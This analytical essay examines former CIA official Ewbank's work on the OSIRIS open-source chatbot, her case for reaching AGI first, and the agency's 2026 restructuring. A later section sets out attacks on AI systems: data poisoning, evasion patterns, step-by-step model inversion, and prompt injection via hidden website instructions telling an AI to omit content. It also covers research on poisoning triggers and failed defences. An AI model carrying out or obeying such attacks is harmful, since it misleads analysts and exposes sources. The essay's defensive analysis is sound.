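Martin and Manson reported in Bloomberg on 26 September 2023 that the CIA planned to release the tool soon to all 18 American intelligence agencies, but not to policymakers or the public. Randy Nixon, who ran the open-source branch, promised that users could see the original source of what they were reading and that the chatbot would cite sources for its answers. The CIA didn't say which model it would use.

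In March 2024, Raman said that language models were already helping with open-source work. Two months later, Bajak reported that thousands of analysts were using OSIRIS, which ran on models from several commercial companies. OSIRIS therefore launched in Ewbank's last few months or soon after she left, but her staff developed it while she was in charge.

OSIRIS has thousands of users, which is a good sign, but that doesn't show how often they use it or how often it is wrong. The CIA has not published an error rate. Mulchandani called OSIRIS "an absolute home run", but he oversaw the project, so his praise, like Ewbank's, is not independent. He also said that generative AI was best treated as a "crazy, drunk friend", who may come up with a surprising idea but also makes things up.

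Ewbank went further than Mulchandani, saying on SpyCast that, to the CIA's understanding, OSIRIS was the most advanced use of a large language model anywhere in government and potentially in industry at the time. She offered no comparison to support this claim. She would have had trouble making one, since companies don't publish everything they build and other agencies keep much of their AI work secret.

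The CIA wasn't the first to use generative AI for summaries. In 2019 the contractor Rhombus Power used it in Sable Spear, a Defense Intelligence Agency project on Chinese fentanyl trafficking, to summarise evidence for possible criminal cases. Bajak reported that the operation found twice as many companies engaged in illegal or suspicious trade as human analysts had found alone, and 400 percent more people. This supports Ewbank's argument about working with machines, although the additional results are useful only if those companies and people were correctly identified.

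### Why the CIA started with open sources

Ewbank encouraged her staff to experiment with AI on open-source material, where mistakes usually do little harm. If a model garbles a newspaper article, an analyst can check the original. The agency also loses very little if the model leaks the article, whereas a leaked report from a human source could get that person killed.

But American intelligence agencies use "open source" to describe data that governments can buy, including location records from mobile phones, as well as newspapers, according to Martin and Manson. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence had raised concerns about such purchases. Experimenting with this data may be safe for the CIA and its spies but still intrude on the people whose phones produced it. Nixon said the agency closely followed privacy laws. The sources contain no information on whether OSIRIS uses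 phone location data.

### What automation cost

Ewbank spoke openly about the disadvantages of the change. She had been a keen reader of the old service, loved the expertise of the people who produced it, and said she "felt lost, in a sense" when the agency moved to technology. Some of the branch's staff were also attached to the old way of working.

She didn't say exactly what went missing, but it's fairly easy to guess. Someone who has read the same state newspaper for 20 years may notice that a minister has slipped from second to fifth in a list of names, but a summary would probably leave the list out. An analyst can follow a link to check a sentence in the summary, but has no obvious way to spot what was omitted.

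During the Cuban Missile Crisis in 1962, the Soviets feared that diplomatic channels would be too slow, so they announced over Radio Moscow that they would remove their missiles. American monitors worked with British partners to translate the message and get it to the White House, according to the CIA. Software could now do that much faster, but with nuclear war at stake, the president would still want a person to check the translation.

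In her Aspen paper, Ewbank wrote that OSIRIS builds on decades of human knowledge and carefully selected data, with guidance from specialists. The agency will need to keep training these specialists, because knowledge of a country's media goes out of date as editors, slogans and governments change.

### Why OSIRIS doesn't write finished analysis

Ewbank stressed in the same paper that OSIRIS "does not produce analytic products". Analysts still write the assessments that go to policymakers. OSIRIS helps specialists make sense of a large amount of material, and they can use the chatbot to question assumptions or explore other scenarios.

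Her colleagues explained the reasons more fully. CIA analysts have to show where their conclusions came from, and Juliane Gallina, Ewbank's successor, said the agency's AI tools must do the same. Linda Weissgold, who retired as head of the Directorate of Analysis in 2023, doubted that any president would accept "the black box just told me so" as the reason for an assessment.

Deception is another reason. Zachery Tyson Brown, a former defence intelligence officer, compared analysis to doing a jigsaw while somebody steals your pieces and adds pieces from another puzzle. If a government plants a false story and 100 websites copy it, a tool that counts reports may treat one lie as 100 confirmations. Better language models may detect more of these copies, but the analyst still has to ask who wanted the story published.

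The line between summary and analysis is less clear than Ewbank suggested. OSIRIS has to group reports into events and leave out most of the detail, and those choices affect what an analyst thinks is important. Her distinction does make clear that a named person is responsible for the final judgement, but it would protect policymakers better if analysts also regularly read some of the raw material.

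Some public evidence bears on Ewbank's plan to apply open-source lessons to secret systems. In May 2024, Mulchandani wouldn't say whether the CIA was using generative AI for anything major on classified networks. By July, Raman was saying publicly that intelligence analysts used it in classified settings to search for information, help with writing and suggest counterarguments, according to Washington Technology's *The US intelligence community is embracing generative AI* (2024). In April 2025, she said the CIA had such tools on its top secret systems, The Washington Times (2025) reported. The order of events fits Ewbank's plan, although the CIA hasn't said how much of the secret work grew out of OSIRIS.

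## Her statements since leaving, and what became of the directorate, 2024 to 2026

Ewbank was still in office on 3 January 2024, when she recorded an interview for AFIO, an association of former intelligence officers. She retired soon afterwards. On 7 February the CIA (2024) announced that its director, William Burns, had appointed Juliane Gallina to succeed her. Gallina had been Ewbank's deputy and, before that, the agency's chief information officer. She had a more technical background than Ewbank, with graduate training in electrical engineering and experience as a vice president at IBM. Burns's decision to promote from within the directorate suggests he wanted continuity.

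Ewbank told The Entropy Podcast that she had seen colleagues leave government on a Friday, start a company the following Monday and not cope very well. She spent about six weeks walking the Camino de Santiago alone. She later founded a consultancy, Andaman Strategic Advisors, joined company boards and became a paid speaker.

Her new work gives her a financial interest in some of the subjects she talks about. Leading Authorities, a speakers' bureau, lists her fee as $20,000 to $35,000 for a talk in the eastern United States and up to $75,000 in Europe or Asia. She serves on the boards of companies that work on deepfake detection and dark-web data. She also promotes "Mind Sovereignty", a trademarked framework for protecting people's judgement from manipulation.

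People who worry about deepfakes are more likely to hire her, though this doesn't make her claims wrong. The bureau states on its page that deepfake fraud will cost American businesses over $40 billion a year by 2027. The number seems to come from a 2024 Deloitte forecast that generative AI of all kinds could push American fraud losses to $40 billion. The bureau changed "could" to "will" and attributed the whole amount to deepfakes.

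### Combining different kinds of intelligence

In her October 2024 paper for the Aspen Institute, Ewbank predicted that the intelligence agencies would concentrate on "multimodal" models, by which she meant models that combine different kinds of intelligence, such as satellite images, intercepted communications and reports from human sources. Technology companies usually use the word for models that handle text, images and sound.

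Suppose a satellite photographs 60 trucks at a depot, an intercepted call mentions a fuel order, and a source reports that a general has cancelled all leave. Three analysts in separate offices, each seeing one report, might consider it routine. A model with access to all three could link them to the same brigade in the same week.

But agencies deliberately keep such reports apart and let only a few people see what a particular source has said, because the details could reveal who the source is. A model trained on everything puts those details in one place, and anyone who can question it might get some of them out. Ewbank didn't discuss this in the paper, although she wrote about a closely related attack the following year.

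### The case for reaching AGI first

The paper ends with a much larger claim. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work, though definitions vary. Ewbank wrote that achieving it first was "a national security imperative" for the United States. Her argument has four steps:

1. China wants to lead the world in AI by 2030 and is trying to build AGI.
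2. AGI could give the Chinese Communist Party even more control over society.
3. The country that gets AGI first will gain a significant strategic advantage.
4. If that country is the United States, AI will develop in line with democratic values and human rights.

She best supports the general point behind the first step, that China is a serious rival, citing FBI reports that China uses AI to collect Americans' personal data and make its spying more efficient. The second step is plausible, since the Chinese state already uses AI for surveillance, but she offers it only as a possibility.

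She assumes the third step. The paper doesn't say what the advantage would consist of or how long it would last. A ten-year lead would matter a great deal, but a four-month lead might not, unless the first country could do something decisive in that time. In April 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that nearly matched American frontier models and that anyone could download, according to The Cipher Brief's *The Last Undefended Perimeter* (2026). Ewbank had warned in 2022 that China was stealing American technology. If China stole the first AGI, the American lead could be very short.

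The fourth step is the weakest. An American company or agency could build AGI and use it badly, or fail to control it. Democratic values would have to come from laws, courts and the people in charge. Ewbank's paper sets out ethical aims but doesn't explain how they would bind the system's owner.

In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman made a serious objection to arguments like hers. They argued that a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, defeats its own purpose. If the winner would gain overwhelming power, its rivals have a reason to sabotage the project or even go to war before it succeeds. Hurrying also makes the developers more likely to lose control of the system. And a small group in charge of something so powerful could threaten democracy at home, which Ewbank wants to protect.

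The usual reply is that a lead gives a country time to work on safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a country with a comfortable lead could slow down at the most dangerous stage, while one nearly level with a rival could not. This is a good reason to want a lead, but only if the leader does slow down. Ewbank doesn't say in her paper that the United States should slow down.

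Some invented numbers illustrate what the disagreement depends on. Suppose that if the United States rushes, it has an 80 percent chance of getting AGI first and, if it does, a 30 percent chance of losing control of it. If it takes care, those chances fall to 60 percent and 10 percent.

| | Rushing | Taking care |
|---|---|---|
| United States first, in control | 56% | 54% |
| United States first, loses control | 24% | 6% |
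| China first | 20% | 40% |

Rushing and taking care give almost the same chance of the outcome Ewbank wants. Taking care lowers the risk of losing control by 18 percentage points but raises the risk that China wins by 20. It is the better choice if losing control would be more than about 11 percent worse than losing the race. People who think an uncontrolled AGI could kill everyone would readily choose care, while those who think that danger is remote and Chinese dominance would be permanent would rush. Ewbank's paper covers only the danger of Chinese dominance.

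### Four ways to attack an AI system

In her 2025 article on counter-AI for The Cipher Brief, Ewbank took the weaknesses of AI systems more seriously. In the Aspen paper she had used "counter-AI" broadly, to include studying an adversary's AI and fighting the adversary's disinformation. In the article she mostly meant protecting AI systems from manipulation, and she described four kinds of attack.

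In data poisoning, an attacker corrupts the examples a model learns from. Ewbank imagines an insider who alters a bank's lending records so that its loan system later rejects qualified applicants from certain neighbourhoods. If the bank had a million records, including 1,000 from one district with 50 defaults, marking another 100 of the district's loans as defaults would raise its apparent default rate from 5 to 15 percent. Only 0.01 percent of the bank's records would have changed, so the system's overall accuracy would look normal.

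Later research supports her concern. In October 2025 Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 poisoned documents could plant a hidden trigger in a language model, and that poisoning larger models with far more training data didn't take many more. But the trigger only made the models produce gibberish, and planting a subtle political bias might be harder.

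An evasion attack changes a model's input without altering the model. In Ewbank's example, an adversary paints a pattern on its vehicles, perhaps one that people can't see, and a military drone misclassifies them as civilian infrastructure. Researchers showed in 2018 that a few stickers could make an image classifier label a stop sign as a speed limit sign, but the stickers were easy to see. Invisible changes work best when the attacker can edit the digital image directly, because dust, distance and bad light can keep a camera from picking up a faint pattern on a real truck. Ewbank says the attack needs no hacking, which is true on the battlefield, but the adversary would first have to develop the pattern using the drone's model or a similar one.

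Model inversion uses a trained model to reconstruct the data behind it. An attacker might give a facial recognition system a blurred face and read its confidence score for person number seven. The attacker then adjusts the image, keeps any change that raises the score and repeats this thousands of times. The result can be a recognisable picture of someone whose photographs the developers used in training.

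Ewbank's account of this attack contains some mistakes, including confusing model theft with inversion. She says that a "landmark 2020 paper" showed how to "steal" commercial facial recognition models by inversion, using only queries. Stealing a model means making a copy that behaves like the original, which mainly harms the company that built it. Inversion recovers information about the model's training data, in this case photographs, and harms the people in them.

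She doesn't name the paper, but the best match is *The Secret Revealer* (2020) by Yuheng Zhang and colleagues. They attacked standard research models, not commercial products, and had full access to the models' internal workings. They also used a second AI system, trained on public photographs, to keep their guesses looking like real faces. Their pictures were reconstructions, which can be a good likeness but are not the original photographs. Other researchers had used confidence scores to recover faces from simpler models in 2015, so her broader warning is sound. However, an outsider who can only send queries has a harder job than she suggests.

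Prompt injection is the attack most relevant to the CIA's chatbots. A language model receives both its instructions and the material it is working on as text, so it can end up following instructions hidden in the material. A foreign ministry could hide a sentence on its website telling any AI that reads the page to leave out the paragraph about troop movements. An analyst who asked for a summary would see nothing wrong. Ewbank calls prompt injection the top risk for applications built on language models, but she discusses it alongside users who coax a model into writing malware. Researchers usually call that jailbreaking, and the attacker is the user rather than an outsider deceiving the user.

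### Whether the defences have improved

Ewbank called existing defences "woefully inadequate". She quoted a 2024 statement by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets technical standards for the American government, that available defences "currently lack robust assurances that they fully mitigate the risks". In March 2025, NIST published a new edition of its guidance with more on generative AI, in which it noted that attackers had broken many published defences and that the most widely used methods had no mathematical proof of security.

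That October, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. They let the attacker study each defence and adapt to it, as a real attacker would. Most of the defences failed more than 90 percent of the time, though the original reports on most of the 12 had recorded almost no successful attacks.

Evidence from 2026 concerns the cruder method of filling the internet with false pages and waiting for AI to find them. The Soufan Center (2026), a security research organisation, reported that language models occasionally link to websites and social media posts from foreign influence operations. The Cipher Brief's *AI Summaries Are Susceptible to Manipulation* (2026) described low-quality sites that had the most effect on conspiratorial searches, where little authoritative material competed with them. This should concern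 an intelligence agency, because its analysts often ask about obscure subjects with few reliable sources.

Ewbank was right that the defences were weak. Her remedies include training models on examples of attacks, watching for odd behaviour and hiring red teams to attack systems before an enemy does. She leaves out the simpler precaution of limiting what a model can do if someone fools it. If a chatbot that reads foreign websites can't send messages or open secret files, a hidden instruction may spoil its summary but can't make it leak a source's name.

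### Safety testing and a vulnerable AGI

Ewbank also gave cautious support to testing the most advanced models for safety. She reported that some experts wanted rigorous tests before release and throughout a model's life. She noted that private ownership of the models made this legally and politically difficult, but concluded that "some form of safety assurance is needed". She didn't say who should run the tests or whether a failed test should stop a release. Unless testers can block a release, a company could release a model even after they find a serious flaw in it.

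In the article, Ewbank also qualified her earlier argument that the first country to build AGI would gain an enormous advantage. She still thought so, but only if the system could withstand attack. "A vulnerable AGI might prove worse than no AGI at all," she wrote. An adversary who could secretly steer such a system would influence every decision that depended on it, and the more the government trusted it, the more damage the adversary could do.

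This point is strong, but it is in tension with the Aspen paper. If a vulnerable AGI could be worse than none, the United States shouldn't rely on one until it can defend it, and Ewbank believed that nobody yet knew how to defend even today's much simpler systems. Her two positions are consistent if the imperative is to be first with a secure AGI. But a government that was ahead might then have to wait while China caught up, and she doesn't say whether she would accept that.

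### Deepfakes and trust

Ewbank told The Entropy Podcast that generative AI had "supercharged" the speed, scale and reach of cyber operations. She thought attackers would always move faster than defenders because they are more willing to take risks. Her biggest worry was Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group that has broken into American power, water and transport systems, apparently to disrupt them in a crisis. She couldn't say with confidence that all the intruders were gone. The group became known for using ordinary tools already on a network, so its success is due more to old, badly defended systems than to AI.

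She dismissed impressive individual deepfake videos as "a party trick" and said the real target was trust. She argued that people could no longer believe their eyes and ears, which was damaging their trust in government and in one another. She also blamed commercial platforms, whose algorithms gradually narrow what people see. She proposed reviving civics lessons in American schools and using them to teach children how to judge what they find online.

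Others have since described the same danger. The Soufan Center warned that audiences might stop believing any source. *The Last Undefended Perimeter* cites research by the detection company Sensity AI, which found more than a thousand AI-generated Russian videos aimed separately at Ukrainian soldiers, Ukrainian civilians and Western audiences. The count is good evidence of effort, but it doesn't show how many people believed the videos. The same article cites experiments in which conversations with AI shifted political attitudes by about 10 points in some settings. Those experiments tested chatbots, so they are weak evidence about the effects of fake video.

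Digital literacy lessons are sensible but can backfire. Emma Hoes and colleagues found in 2024 that common measures against misinformation, including media literacy tips, made people more sceptical of true information as well as false. A pupil who learns only that any video might be fake may dismiss a real recording of a war crime, which would help the government that committed it. So lessons would also have to teach children how to recognise reliable evidence.

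### The DDI becomes the Directorate of Mission Systems

Ewbank's old directorate became the Directorate of Mission Systems (DMS) in 2026, according to the CIA's text of a 30 June speech by its director, John Ratcliffe (*Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon Web Services Summit*, 2026). The new directorate handles cybersecurity, data and infrastructure. It is not responsible for offensive cyber work or open-source intelligence, which were two of the old directorate's main jobs.

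The Center for Cyber Intelligence, which breaks into foreign networks, is now a mission center. Ratcliffe called it the "sword" and the DMS the "shield". Neither his published text nor FedScoop's *CIA restructures tech, acquisition offices for the age of AI* (2026) says where the open-source branch, which housed OSIRIS, went.

The change partly reverses the 2015 plan, which put the agency's digital specialists in one directorate. It might still serve Ewbank's aim of integration, because mission centers draw on all the directorates. But the open-source branch, where she tested new tools, is no longer in the same directorate as the people who run the CIA's secret systems, which could make it harder to pass on what the branch learns.

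Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, defended the change that September. He said cyber operations had made possible the raid in which American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro (Otto, 2026, *CIA's Michael Ellis says cyber intelligence is changing how the agency operates*), but he gave no details of how. The raid took place in early January 2026, and neither Ellis nor Ratcliffe said when the cyber center got its new status. If the change came after the raid, the raid is evidence of what the cyber team could already do inside the DDI.

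The CIA also began buying technology faster. Ratcliffe said it used to take up to 24 months to acquire a new system for the whole agency and at least nine more to check its security. The agency now aims to complete most purchases within six months, and he counted nearly 400 in half a year. That is a large improvement if the purchases are comparable, but the count doesn't show how big they were or whether officers use what the agency bought. He also didn't explain how the security checks had changed, which matters because a poisoned model can work normally for months, as Ewbank's article notes.

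Other intelligence agencies were reorganising too. According to *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (Collins, 2026), the president told the agencies in a June 2026 memorandum to buy and adopt AI faster, and the National Security Agency planned new mission centers of its own, including one for AI. The end of the DDI is therefore weak evidence that the CIA's leaders thought Ewbank's directorate had failed.

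### Ratcliffe and Ewbank on risk

Ratcliffe said the CIA would "take smart risks, experiment, and course correct as we go", and that it couldn't wait for a risk-free approach to new technology because there wasn't one. Ewbank had told SpyCast in 2024 that failing to move while adversaries were moving aggressively was "an unacceptable risk to the agency". Both treat delay as a danger and cite foreign rivals as the reason. Officials who want to buy technology quickly often say this, so the similarity doesn't show that he got the idea from her.

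In the same speech, however, Ratcliffe said it would not be misplaced to compare the capabilities of frontier AI models to "digital nuclear weapons". Correcting course works when mistakes are small and visible, such as a bad translation tool that an office can replace in a week. But nobody would run a nuclear arsenal by experimenting and fixing problems afterwards, and Ratcliffe didn't say which of the CIA's uses of AI were too dangerous for that approach. Ewbank had at least suggested experimenting first with open-source material, and by 2025 she was asking for some assurance that the most powerful models were safe.
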